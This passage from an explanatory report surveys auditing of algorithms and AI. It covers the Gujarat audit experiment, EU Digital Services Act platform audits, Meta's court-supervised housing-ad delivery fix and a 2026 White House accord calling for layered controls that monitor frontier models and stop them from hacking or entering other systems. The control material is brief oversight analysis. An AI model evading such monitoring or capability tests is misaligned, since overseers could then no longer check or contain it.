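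The likely reason is that random visits found fewer extreme polluters. When officials chose which plants to inspect, they visited half of them less than once a year, while the plants they expected to be dirtiest could get ten visits. In simulations based on the experiment, inspections that officials targeted reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

Random selection is therefore a good way to choose auditors, because it stops them from depending on their clients' goodwill, but a poor way to choose which companies to inspect if officials have some idea who the worst offenders are. Duflo and colleagues judged that even Gujarat's regulator had poor information about pollution. An AI regulator may have much less information, as in New York, where complaints about hiring tools were rare. *Outsider Oversight* proposes a national system for reporting harm from algorithms,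 partly to help direct audits where they are most needed.

### Why AI audits are harder to recheck

The rechecks in Gujarat worked because two people who test the same chimney by the same method should get similar readings, and the law sets a limit on those readings. Bias has no agreed measure. Whether Amsterdam's original fraud model treated Dutch or non-Dutch applicants worse depended on the measure. An auditor could report only the most convenient measure, and a recheck would confirm that the result was accurate. A law can prescribe a formula, as New York's does, but a recheck would then miss any bias the formula doesn't capture.

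Dangerous capabilities are even harder to check. If a tester can't get a model to help design a weapon, the model may lack the ability, or the tester may not have found the right way to ask. If a second tester succeeds, that doesn't show the first was dishonest. The threshold may also be unclear. METR, for example, could not say for certain whether Anthropic's models had crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. Without an agreed right answer, a regulator can't base auditors' pay on their accuracy.

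Access is the other large difference. A plant in Gujarat that submitted no audit risked being closed and losing its water and electricity, whereas AI companies usually decide what outsiders may see. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers studying its advertising algorithm, and Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action. *Outsider Oversight* calls lack of access the most serious weakness of AI auditing.

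The conflict of interest also arises in AI auditing, and studies in other industries have found similar effects. Drivers avoid emissions testing stations that have failed their cars, and an analysis of nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers found that inspectors were more lenient at sites they had visited before. But reassigning AI auditors every year could be wasteful, because they need time to learn how a company's systems work. Duflo and colleagues make the same point about financial auditors and suggest longer assignments in such cases. Assigning auditors at random would also achieve little if only two or three firms could audit the most advanced models.

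### Two audits that companies commissioned

The audits of HireVue and pymetrics show how a company can influence an audit without anyone falsifying a result. According to *Outsider Oversight*, ORCAA's audit of HireVue reviewed the documentation for only one of the company's candidate assessments and did not independently evaluate its data or models. HireVue also controlled the publicity. It claimed in the headline of a 2021 announcement that it "Leads the Industry" in its commitment to transparent and ethical AI, but required people to sign a non-disclosure agreement to read the audit.

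The pymetrics auditors had more access and published their methods and results. But pymetrics helped decide what questions they would ask, in what they called a "cooperative audit", and their contract restricted what they could share. Their answers may well be correct, but an employer can't learn from them about matters the questions left out. For instance, an audit confined to fairness does not establish whether a tool picks good employees.

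Gujarat's reform would not have solved this problem by itself. An independent body could have assigned HireVue an auditor at random, paid the fee and arranged a recheck. But if HireVue had still limited the audit to one assessment, the second auditor would have confirmed the first one's findings about that assessment and learned nothing about the others. In Gujarat, the audit rules already specified which pollutants to measure. An AI version of the reform would also need someone other than the company to set the audit's scope.

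### What auditors reported in 2022

*Who Audits the Auditors?* includes a survey of people involved in AI auditing, conducted before New York began enforcing its law. Of the 152 respondents, 56 had worked on an audit. Only 7% of the auditors used a standardised framework and set of tools. About half of the contractors and outsiders lacked access to data or technical details they needed, but none of the companies' own auditors reported this problem.

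Four in five auditors had, at least once in their careers, recommended a change that the company did not make. Other answers suggest that the problem was common. Some 65% said they could not get companies to commit to fixing what an audit found, and 53% lacked the power to require changes before a system went into use.

Most auditors (82%) agreed in principle that at least some of their documentation should be public, but when the researchers asked 43 of them for a link to their work, only four supplied audit results. Several cited confidentiality agreements with clients. The respondents were mainly American and may not have been typical, and the field has grown since. The figures are therefore best read as describing auditing before legislators began to require it.

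### Proposals for a better system, and which became law

*Outsider Oversight*, published the same year, proposed changes based on how auditing works in finance, medicine and other fields. Vetted auditors would get access to companies' systems, if necessary through a controlled interface that protects trade secrets. The American standards institute NIST already tests face recognition software this way. A professional body would accredit auditors, including academics, journalists, law firms and campaign groups, and could withdraw accreditation from anyone who misused a company's data. Professional standards would limit when a company could sue an auditor.

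An oversight board would supervise the auditors, as an American board has done for auditors of public companies since the accounting fraud at Enron. It could require companies to change auditors periodically and ban auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit. A regulator or accreditation body could choose the auditor or pay it from a central fund. A registry would hold the results of every audit, at least in summary.

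Respondents to the survey in *Who Audits the Auditors?* ranked accreditation among their lowest priorities for regulation, although 95% wanted audits to be compulsory for at least some systems.

Parts of the programme have since become law. The EU's Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers obtain data from the largest online platforms. The EU's AI Act includes a form of accreditation, in which national authorities must approve the outside bodies that check certain high-risk systems. New York requires published summaries but has no registry. Legal protection for auditors has advanced less, since the European access rules do not give them general immunity from lawsuits.

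The reform tested in Gujarat, in which companies no longer choose and pay their own auditors, has made the least progress in AI. Under all three laws, the audited company normally still chooses and pays its auditor. Leading American AI companies have agreed to hire outside auditors, but the rules for those auditors are unsettled.

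## Yearly audits of large platforms under the EU Digital Services Act

Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), as in most AI auditing, the audited company chooses and pays its auditor. But the European Commission can also investigate and fine these companies, so its findings offer a check on the auditors' conclusions. The strictest duties apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, TikTok, X and Google Search. Much of the concern is about two kinds of AI: recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or products each user sees, and advertising systems, which choose who sees which advertisement.

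### From risk assessment to fine

Each year, a very large platform must complete five steps:

1. It assesses the "systemic risks" of its service, including the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections and public health (Article 34).
2. It takes reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce those risks (Article 35).
3. It hires an independent auditor to check whether it has met its duties under the Act (Article 37).
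4. It responds to the auditor's recommendations and gives reasons for any it rejects.
5. It publishes the risk assessment, the audit report and its response.

The Commission can demand information, open an investigation and, if it finds a breach, fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

A platform must also assess the risks of any new feature likely to have a critical impact before launching it. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, cites TikTok's failure to do this for a programme that rewarded users for watching videos. TikTok later withdrew the programme from the EU following a Commission investigation rather than an audit.

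### What the auditor does

An EU regulation published in 2024 sets out how auditors should work. They can test a company's controls, meaning its internal procedures, or test directly whether the company did what the law requires, which auditors call substantive testing. Suppose an auditor is checking the duty to confirm receipt when a user reports illegal content. To test the controls, the auditor might check that the company has a policy on confirmations and that someone monitors it. For a substantive test, the auditor might take 200 real reports and count how many users received a confirmation.

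The auditor then reaches one of three conclusions on each duty:

- "Positive" means the auditor has reasonable assurance, a high but not absolute level of confidence, that the platform complied.
- "Positive with comments" means the platform complied, but the auditor recommends improvements or has remarks about the benchmarks the platform used.
- "Negative" means the platform did not comply.

The auditor also gives an overall opinion, which is normally negative if the auditor reaches a negative conclusion on even one duty.

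### The published rounds

EY, Deloitte and KPMG, three of the "Big Four" accounting firms, carried out 17 of the 19 audits in the first round in 2024. Every report except Wikipedia's included negative conclusions, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*.

The second round, in 2025, covered 23 services. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found that positive conclusions on individual duties rose from 72% to 79%, while negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. The positive, "positive with comments" and negative shares add up to 100%, so they seem to leave out duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion. Negative conclusions may therefore have fallen partly because auditors declined to judge some duties.

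The overall opinions are a poor guide to which platforms are safest. In 2025, 19 services received a negative opinion, Snapchat's was positive with comments, and only Stripchat, a pornographic webcam site, got a fully positive one. Wikipedia went from no negative conclusions to the highest share of any service. X had no negative individual conclusions, but its overall opinion was negative because the Commission had so many investigations open. For the same reason, the auditor of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion.

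Auditors were toughest on a duty that is easy to test, which is to promptly tell anyone who reports illegal content what the platform decided and how to challenge the decision. In 2025, 43% of the conclusions on this duty were negative. On the much vaguer duty to reduce systemic risks, only 9% were negative, 30% were positive and 43% were positive with comments. Auditors reached no conclusion on that duty in 17% of cases.

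Compliance with the duties specific to recommender systems appeared to improve sharply. KPMG counted no negative conclusions on these duties in 2025, compared with 13% to 25% a year earlier, depending on the part of the duties. For about half of the services, the conclusion moved from "negative" to "positive with comments", which suggests that companies acted on some of the auditors' criticisms. But these duties mainly require a platform to explain how it ranks content and to give users some choice, so a platform can comply even if its feed still harms people.

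Some of the 2026 reports had not appeared by 1 December. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) found that most companies now compared their protection of children with guidelines the Commission had issued in July 2025. Pornhub again refused to introduce age checks across its site, arguing that they would drive people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected this reasoning and found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running.

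### Why auditors declined to judge

In the first round, the auditors of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and AliExpress gave no opinion on how those platforms had assessed and reduced systemic risks. The Commission was already investigating all four. The European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG, had advised auditors to withhold judgement in many such cases because the Commission might hold important evidence they hadn't seen.

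This worry is reasonable, but an auditor can say what its own evidence shows without predicting the regulator's decision. Albert suspects that the firms also feared legal or professional trouble if the Commission later contradicted them. Investigations and appeals can take years, and during that time the policy can leave a platform without an audit opinion on the duties that most concern the regulator. Albert also cites Daniel Holznagel's argument that the policy's legal basis is doubtful. By December 2025 the Commission had not formally addressed the question.

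FTI, which audited X in 2024, did not follow the group's advice. It was the only auditor in that round to reach negative conclusions on systemic risk. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected the risks. X said it had assessed the data risks separately but failed to produce the assessment. FTI also criticised X's policy of leaving some borderline posts up while showing them to fewer people. X had counted the policy only as a safeguard, although leaving such posts up could also create risk.

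X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, citing the Commission's investigation, uncertainty about the law and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI. It then replaced FTI, the only firm that had criticised its handling of systemic risk, with BDO, a member of the European Contact Group. X could expect BDO to stay silent, and BDO reached no conclusions on the duties under investigation. The Act doesn't require a company to keep the same auditor, and in other cases changing auditors can protect independence.

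### The auditors' conclusions beside the Commission's findings

The table compares what auditors and the Commission concluded about the same duties. A company can still contest a preliminary finding, which is not a final decision.

| Platform and duty | Auditor | Commission |
|---|---|---|
| X: public archive of advertisements | 2024: positive, according to X; 2025: no conclusion | Breach (December 2025) |
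| X: assessing and reducing systemic risks | 2024: partly negative; 2025: no conclusion | Still investigating |
| TikTok: assessing and reducing systemic risks | 2024: no opinion | Preliminary breach over the "For You" feed (November 2026) |
| Facebook and Instagram: assessing and reducing systemic risks | 2024: no opinion | Preliminary breach over scam advertisements (December 2026) |

The clearest conflict is over X's advertising archive. The Act requires very large platforms to let the public search the advertisements they have shown, so that researchers can find scams or hidden political campaigns. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the Act, for breaching this duty, misleading users with its blue "verified" ticks and obstructing researchers' access to public data. BDO's 2025 audit of X had reached no conclusion on any of the three duties.

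X argued that its 2024 audit had reached a positive conclusion on the archive. The European Commission replied in its *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) that audits inform its supervision but that it need not accept their results "at face-value". It then used the audit report against X. The auditor, FTI, had recorded that it could not access the archive through the interface meant for researchers' software, and that the search results were too hard for an average user to handle. The auditor and the Commission had therefore seen some of the same faults but drawn different conclusions. X blamed the access problem on a bug, which it said it had fixed in July 2024.

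The audit was only a small part of the evidence. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) describes how the Commission combined X's answers to its questions with independent studies, expert interviews and its own tests. Those tests showed that every report from X's advertisement archive took 200 seconds, even an empty one, because the search tool had to check for updates 100 times at two-second intervals. Commission staff bypassed the delay and got accurate reports in 15 seconds. In a French research institute's sample of advertisements shown to users, only 58% appeared in the archive. In principle, outsiders could have found most of this without confidential access, so an auditor with X's cooperation could have found it too.

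The Commission has not yet issued a finding on systemic risk that could be compared with FTI's negative conclusions, but a later scandal suggests that FTI's concern about X's assessments was justified. In late 2025 and early 2026, people used X's AI chatbot, Grok, to turn photographs of real people into sexualised images. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of such images of children at 23,000 or more and argues that the Act's risk framework should have helped prevent the scandal. FTI had not predicted this harm, and nobody knows whether X would have prevented it by following FTI's recommendations. In its 2026 risk assessment, X acknowledged that AI makes such images cheaper to produce but mostly treated them as coming from outside its platform.

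TikTok and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, have no audit opinion from 2024 to compare with the Commission's findings on systemic risk. On 6 November 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not adequately assessed or reduced the "rabbit hole" effect of its feed. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) explains that the feed can keep recommending similar videos about sadness, isolation or body image to someone who has watched a few. Earlier preliminary findings that year concerned TikTok's addictive design and its protection of minors. *EU finds TikTok failed to keep children's accounts private from adults* (Euronews, 2026) reports that one problem was the privacy of children's accounts.

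Meta's own risk assessments became evidence against it. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes millions of scam advertisements that users saw billions of times, including some with AI-generated endorsements from public figures. Meta had identified this risk, but the risk remained largely unchanged over the company's first four yearly assessments. An assessment can therefore help a regulator even if it didn't lead the company to fix the problem. But Selbst's argument about impact assessments implies that companies may then write less candidly. X argued similarly in its own case that reliance on risk assessments creates adverse incentives.

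Auditors and the Commission may also have been judging different things. An auditor gives one conclusion on a platform's whole system for assessing risks, whereas the Commission can spend two years investigating a single risk. Even if Meta's auditor had reached a positive conclusion, it might not have examined scam advertisements closely.

### Accounting firms as algorithm auditors

Before the first audit reports appeared, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) warned in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* that the "standardising grip of traditional auditors" could stifle more ambitious ways of examining algorithms. They feared that audit firms with many other clients would divide the work among subcontractors, finish it to tight deadlines and favour the methods they already used to audit company accounts.

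Albert's review of the first 19 reports supports part of this warning. On systemic risk, auditors mostly checked whether a platform had a documented process, had linked each risk to a safeguard, and had paperwork that matched the Act. For example, auditors advised at least three platforms to write clearer policies on when a new feature needs a risk assessment. They did not judge whether any particular feature should have had one, a judgment that would have required them to decide what counts as a critical impact. Power's theory of auditing predicts this preference for procedures that auditors can check.

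*A cross-domain framework for auditing algorithms* (Harpenau, Abbasi and Wiewiorra, 2025) describes other methods, such as collecting data from real users or using "sock puppets", fake accounts that imitate people with chosen characteristics. To test for rabbit holes, an auditor could set up 100 identical accounts, have 50 of them watch videos about loneliness to the end, and compare what the feed then shows each group. Fake accounts imitate people imperfectly, and platforms often block them, but an auditor working for the platform could ask it to allow the test.

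The accounting firms run tests as well as reviewing paperwork. KPMG reports that auditors usually combined tests of controls with substantive tests when examining systemic risk duties. For recommender systems, no platform's controls were reliable enough for auditors to rely on them entirely. However, the audit reports often gave little detail about methods, so outsiders can't easily tell how demanding the tests were.

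The best argument for these audits is that repeating them builds up records and trained staff. According to KPMG, by 2025 most platforms had a general framework for assessing risk, and their compliance officers were carrying out their main tasks. KPMG sells these audits, however, so it has an interest in presenting them as useful. The Act requires the head of compliance to be independent, report directly to senior management and be protected against removal. This resembles Parker's account of self-regulation, in which compliance staff bring outside demands into a company's decisions, though the head of compliance has no veto over products.

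The records have helped enforcement, as FTI's failed test did in the case against X. But the audit can delay their publication, because a platform doesn't have to publish its risk assessment until the audit is complete. When someone asked for X's assessment, the Commission refused and gave the need to protect the ongoing audit as one reason. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, was not convinced that this justified the refusal.

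### What the Commission can order

An auditor can only recommend changes, and a platform can refuse them, as both X and Pornhub did. But the Commission can order a company to end a breach. It gave X 60 working days to propose a remedy for the misleading ticks, and 90 to submit a plan for the advertising archive and researchers' access, according to the Romanian regulator ANCOM. Brussels Signal's *US Republicans slam EC and censorious online law after X fine* (2026) reports that the required plans included redesigned interfaces and further audits. If X did not comply, it could face repeated penalties of up to 5% of its daily worldwide turnover or, in extreme cases, a suspension of its service in the EU.

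On 15 July 2026 the Commission accepted X's proposed measures. X then had half a year to carry them out, according to Novinky.cz's *Brusel přitvrzuje vůči síti X* (2026). The deadline therefore falls in January 2027, more than three years after the investigation began. Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that X is also asking a court to overturn the fine, with the American government's support.

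The Commission can also accept a company's promises and make them binding. In May 2025 it preliminarily found that TikTok's advertising archive broke the rules, after examining internal documents, testing the tool and interviewing experts (Lacourt, 2025, *European Commission preliminarily findings*). TikTok avoided a fine by offering commitments that addressed all the Commission's concerns. The Commission has fined AliExpress €550 million over illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products. In 2024 AliExpress's auditor, KPMG, had given no opinion on the company's systemic risk duties.

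If the Commission confirms its findings against Meta, it can require effective measures against scam advertisements. Its suggestions include verifying advertisers' identities, sharing warnings with banks and making it easier to report suspected scams in bulk. Meta could then no longer decide for itself that its existing safeguards were enough. Users would benefit only if the new measures reduced the number of scams they saw, and the yearly audits do not establish whether this happens. As Scott and Jahangir point out, the published documents don't address whether companies are keeping users safe.

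## A court-supervised fix for Meta's housing advertisements

Auditors under the Digital Services Act have no agreed measure for deciding whether a platform has done enough about a risk. In 2022 the US Department of Justice and Meta agreed to set one, but only for who sees housing advertisements on Facebook, Instagram and Messenger. Meta had to meet numerical targets, an outside firm checked the results every four months, and a federal judge could enforce the agreement until June 2026.

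### From news reports to a lawsuit

In 2016 ProPublica reported that Facebook (now Meta) let advertisers exclude users by race. According to ProPublica, the company quickly promised a system to catch and review problem advertisements. In August 2018 an official at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) filed a complaint against the company under the Fair Housing Act, which bans discrimination in housing and housing advertisements. HUD formally charged the company on 28 March 2019.

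HUD objected to both targeting and delivery. Targeting is the advertiser's choice of who may see an advertisement, and delivery is Meta's choice of which of those people do see it. If a landlord targets every adult in Chicago but can afford to reach only 2,000 of them, Meta's software chooses which 2,000 see the advertisement.

Fair housing groups had sued Meta over ad targeting, and under a separate settlement in 2019 the company removed targeting options related to race, sex and other protected characteristics for housing advertisements. It also modified its "lookalike" tool, which found users who resembled an advertiser's existing customers. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) cites a later outside audit that found the modified tool was still demographically biased.

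In April 2019, *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019) reported the best-known experiments on ad delivery. HUD had already issued its charge, so the paper can't have prompted it, but the experiments provided public evidence on delivery while the case was pending. The Justice Department sued Meta on 21 June 2022 and filed the settlement the same day. Meta denied wrongdoing and paid a penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Fair Housing Act at the time.

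Imana and colleagues credit journalists, civil rights auditors and academics with showing that the change was needed. Like the Gender Shades researchers, these outsiders could not order a company to do anything. HUD and the Justice Department could take Meta to court, but nobody knows whether they would have pursued ad delivery as far without the outside research.

### How paired advertisements isolate Meta's choices

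If mostly men see an advertisement, the advertiser may have targeted men, or men may have been online more that day. Ali and colleagues developed a method that rules out such explanations. They ran advertisements with different content at the same time, aimed at the same audience, and compared who saw each one.

Suppose an advertisement for lorry drivers and another for nurses target the same 10,000 people, half of them women, with the same budget. Women make up 30% of the people who see the first and 70% of those who see the second. The difference most likely comes from how Meta's system responds to the content of the advertisements. The targeting can't explain it, because it was identical, and women's time online and competition from other advertisers can't easily explain it either, because both advertisements ran under the same conditions.

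Ali and colleagues found that delivery was skewed even when the targeting was highly inclusive, and that an advertisement's content and budget both contributed significantly. The budget can skew delivery without anyone intending it. If other companies pay more to reach women, for example, an advertisement with a small budget will be shown more often to men. The content matters because Meta predicts how relevant an advertisement is to each user. Even if those predictions are accurate on average, they can keep a woman who wants to drive lorries from seeing an advertisement for a lorry-driving job.

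Race is harder to study because Meta doesn't report it to advertisers. Researchers instead use public voter records that list each voter's race. They might upload a list of Black voters from one set of towns and white voters from another as an advertisement's audience, then infer viewers' race from Meta's figures on where people saw the advertisement.

### How the Variance Reduction System works

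The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) required Meta to stop using the modified lookalike tool for housing and to build a Variance Reduction System. "Variance" here means the gap between the people who could have seen an advertisement and those who did, which differs from the usual statistical meaning. The system works in five steps:

1. The advertiser labels the advertisement as housing. Meta also looks for housing advertisements that lack the label.
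2. Meta identifies the eligible audience, which is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one advertisement of any kind on its platforms in the past 30 days. Each group's share of all the advertisements these people saw is the baseline.
3. Once the advertisement is running, Meta calculates each group's share of its impressions, meaning the times it has appeared on someone's screen. The people who have seen it at least once are the actual audience.
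4. Meta measures the gap between the two sets of shares, separately for sex and for estimated race or ethnicity.
5. The system raises or lowers the advertiser's bids for particular users to narrow the gap, then measures again.

Meta takes users' sex from their profiles and estimates their race from surnames and postcodes. It uses only group totals and adds random noise to the race estimates to protect privacy. For sex, the formula is:

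gap = ½ × (|women's baseline share − women's share of impressions| + |men's baseline share − men's share of impressions|)

For example, a flat might be advertised to 600 women, who each saw 100 advertisements in the past month, and 400 men, who each saw 150. Each group saw 60,000 advertisements in total, so the baseline is 50% women and 50% men, even though women are 60% of the people. Of the flat's first 2,000 impressions, 1,300 go to women (65%) and 700 to men (35%). Each share differs from its baseline by 0.15, so the gap is ½ × (0.15 + 0.15) = 0.15, or 15%.

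The system can't undo those impressions, but it can change who gets later ones. If the next 2,000 split into 900 for women and 1,100 for men, the totals become 2,200 and 1,800, or 55% and 45%, and the gap falls to 5%.

The change happens in the auction that Meta runs for each advertising space. Meta scores each advertisement by multiplying the bid by the estimated chance that the user will respond, then adding a score for quality. Suppose the flat's advertiser bids 10 to reach a particular man, his chance of responding is 2% and the quality score is 0.05. The total is 0.25, which loses to a rival's 0.28. If the system multiplies the bid by 1.2, the total rises to 0.29 and he sees the advertisement for the flat. A machine learning model decides whether to adjust the bid up or down, without receiving any individual's sex or race. Advertisers don't learn what the adjustments were.

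### Targets and results

The settlement left the targets to be negotiated later. It would lapse if Meta and the U.S. Department of Justice did not agree on them by the end of 2022, and the department had warned that it would go ahead with the lawsuit if Meta failed to show enough change. The judge allowed a short extension, and the two sides agreed on the targets on 9 January 2023, when Meta launched the system.

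The targets specify the share of advertisements whose gap must be no larger than 10% or 5%. The table lists the targets for advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions beside the results for May to August 2024. The targets come from a letter to the judge by the U.S. Department of Justice (2023), and the results come from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

| | Target, April 2023 | Target, August 2023 | Target, December 2023 onwards | Result, May–August 2024 |
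|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, gap of 10% or less | 82.6% | 87.2% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, gap of 5% or less | 73.2% | 79.1% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, gap of 10% or less | 72.2% | 76.1% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, gap of 5% or less | 54.3% | 57.5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta also met slightly lower targets for all housing advertisements with at least 300 impressions. The targets still allowed some advertisements to have a racial gap above 10%, and about one in seven of the larger advertisements did.

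Meta proposed and paid the independent reviewer, a consulting firm called Guidehouse. The Justice Department had to consent to the choice, and the judge would have chosen the reviewer if Meta and the department had disagreed. The reviewer also could not have previously worked for either side on the case. In most AI audits, nobody outside the company being audited has a say in selecting the auditor.

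Guidehouse recalculated Meta's results from totals that Meta had supplied and got exactly the same figures, which confirmed only Meta's arithmetic. Guidehouse had no data on individual users, so it created artificial data to test the method. It found that the results depended partly on how certain Meta had to be before assigning someone to a racial group, though it accepted Meta's threshold of 50% as normal practice. It also found that some of Meta's samples were too small and that some impressions were missing from the calculations. It estimated that these problems were too minor to change the verdict.

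### What independent tests found

Imana and colleagues tested the system without Meta's help. They ran 36 pairs of identical advertisements, one with the housing label, which switches the system on, and one without it. Half the pairs were for studying race and half for sex. The advertisements were for a hair product, golf, two colleges, insurance and a financial product rather than housing, because Meta requires the label on real housing advertisements. Each ran for 24 hours and cost $20. The audiences came from North Carolina's voter records and had equal numbers of Black and white people and of men and women.

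The system greatly reduced the racial gap, from more than 10% in all 18 pairs to less than 10% in all of them and less than 5% in 15. The gap between the sexes was already below 5% in 15 of the other 18 pairs, so the system had less to correct.

These figures probably make the system look more effective than it is. The researchers couldn't see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it from the average audience of the advertisements that had the system switched on. Those advertisements' audiences were bound to be fairly close to their own average. The hair product gives more direct evidence, because Black users received 60–65% of its advertising impressions without the system and 43–44% with it.

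With the system on, an advertisement reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12%. In four of the six pairs for the hair product, both of the groups compared saw less of the advertisement. Researchers call this levelling down, because the gap closes without anyone gaining access. The two versions ran on separate audiences to keep them from competing with each other, so differences in competition from other advertisers may have affected individual pairs.

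Imana and colleagues also tried a simpler method, splitting the $20 equally among separate campaigns for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. This generally reached more people in every group than Meta's system did for the same money. Housing advertisers can't do this themselves because the settlement bans them from targeting by race or sex, so Meta would have to split the budget for them. Equal budgets also don't guarantee equal impressions. But the result suggests that much of the lost reach came from Meta's design and was avoidable.

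### Outside housing

The settlement covered only housing and related services such as mortgages and home insurance. Meta chose to extend the system to employment and credit, as it had promised in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023). When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair product advertisement as one for jobs or credit, 55–60% of its impressions went to Black users. That was much closer to the result without the system than to the result with the housing label, and the racial gap stayed above 10%. The test used only one advertisement, repeated on three audiences, but it suggests Meta applied the system less strictly where no court had set a target.

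Education advertisements had no such protection. In 2024 three of the four researchers published an audit that found evidence of racial bias in how Meta delivered college advertisements. In the 2025 experiments, advertisements for the two colleges also had a racial gap above 10% in every run without the system. Labelling them as housing brought the gap below 10% each time. Meta therefore already had software that could reduce the bias in college advertisements, but a real college would have no reason to label its advertisements as housing.

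Peter Romer-Friedman, a civil rights lawyer who has brought several cases against Meta, told ProPublica that eliminating algorithmic bias was "a question of will" and had never been a matter of feasibility.

### Weaknesses in the agreed measure

Meta helped negotiate the measure the department used to judge it, and Imana and colleagues identify several ways Meta could meet the targets without helping many people. For example, the formula counts impressions instead of people. If the baseline is half men and half women, Meta could show an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, and the measured gap would be zero.

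The targets also count every advertisement equally, whether it has 1,000 impressions or a million, so Meta could in theory meet them by correcting the small ones and leaving the largest alone. Imana and colleagues estimated the possible effect from a sample of 32,867 political advertisements, assuming that housing advertisements vary in size in a similar way. If Meta left out the largest 19%, as the 81% target for race would allow, 79% of all impressions would go uncorrected. There is no evidence that Meta did this. But Guidehouse's task was to verify the agreed figures, and the researchers recommend that the reviewer also check which advertisements miss the targets.

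The reviewer, Guidehouse, received no information on costs either. The settlement let it request anything necessary to verify the targets, and the judge could settle disputes over access. But the targets did not mention cost or the number of people reached, so Guidehouse could verify full compliance even if advertisers were paying more to reach fewer people. Stronger access rights alone would not have fixed this, because the agreed measure determined what Guidehouse needed to see.

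The reports measure who saw the housing advertisements, and the independent tests used advertisements for other products, so none of the published results show whether more people from any group found a home.

### Who gained authority over the algorithm

Before the settlement, Meta alone decided how its delivery system treated housing advertisements. Afterwards, Meta still designed and ran the system but had to keep the results within the targets. If it missed them, it had to explain why and how it would respond. If it missed them twice in a row, the two sides could start a formal dispute process. If at least 60 days of talks then failed, either side could ask the judge for any remedy the law allowed. Meta could therefore have missed its targets for eight months or more before a judge intervened.

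The judge had a more direct veto over targeting. Before offering housing advertisers a new targeting option, Meta had to give the Justice Department 30 days to object. If the two disagreed about whether the option complied with the settlement, Meta needed the judge's approval to add it. People looking for homes gained no formal role, although anyone could search the active housing advertisements in Meta's public library.

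The arrangement resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, since the company devised the method and public authorities approved the targets and could enforce them. The fine was trivial for a company of Meta's size. A lawsuit was a more serious threat, because it could have led to a court order that Meta had not helped to write. In return for the changes, the department dropped its existing claims and promised not to sue over the same allegations during the settlement's term.

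No dispute seems to have reached the judge in the settlement's first three years. The court record in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, last updated in November 2025, has no entry after January 2023. This could mean that Meta complied well or that the department did not press it hard.

In 2025, the department probably became less willing to enforce the settlement. Its lawsuit had relied partly on disparate impact, the principle that a neutral policy can be unlawful if it harms one group more than others. An executive order (Federal Register, 2025) told all federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. *Discrimination cases unravel as Trump scraps core civil rights tenet* (Mark and Meckler, 2025) reported that the government was dismissing cases and unwinding settlements based on the principle. The order left part of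 the case against Meta intact, because the department had also alleged intentional discrimination.

The public evidence of compliance also stops early. The U.S. Department of Justice's web page on the case, last updated in January 2025, lists five reports by Guidehouse, the last covering the period to August 2024. The settlement required Meta and Guidehouse to keep reporting to the department until it ended, but did not require anyone to publish the reports.

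The settlement and the judge's power to enforce it were due to expire on 27 June 2026. It is unclear whether Meta has kept the system running for housing advertisements since then, which the settlement did not require. The department gave up its original claims when the system launched, so a new lawsuit would have to concern Meta's later conduct.

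## The 2026 White House accord and outside auditors for AI companies

On 29 September 2026, Meta, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI (which a later White House statement lists as SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI of any kind. Each company agreed to have an outside auditor check its safety controls. The accord creates no legal duties, but President Trump called it "morally binding". It is much looser than Meta's housing settlement, in which Meta needed the Justice Department's consent to its choice of outside reviewer and a judge could enforce the targets.

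### The four layers

The accord is two pages long, and one of them holds the signatures. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy the most capable models:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
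2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they identify.

The board committee lets auditors reach directors without going through the managers whose work they criticise. Directors could already overrule managers, so the committee improves the board's information but adds little to its authority.

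### The deadlines and what they leave open

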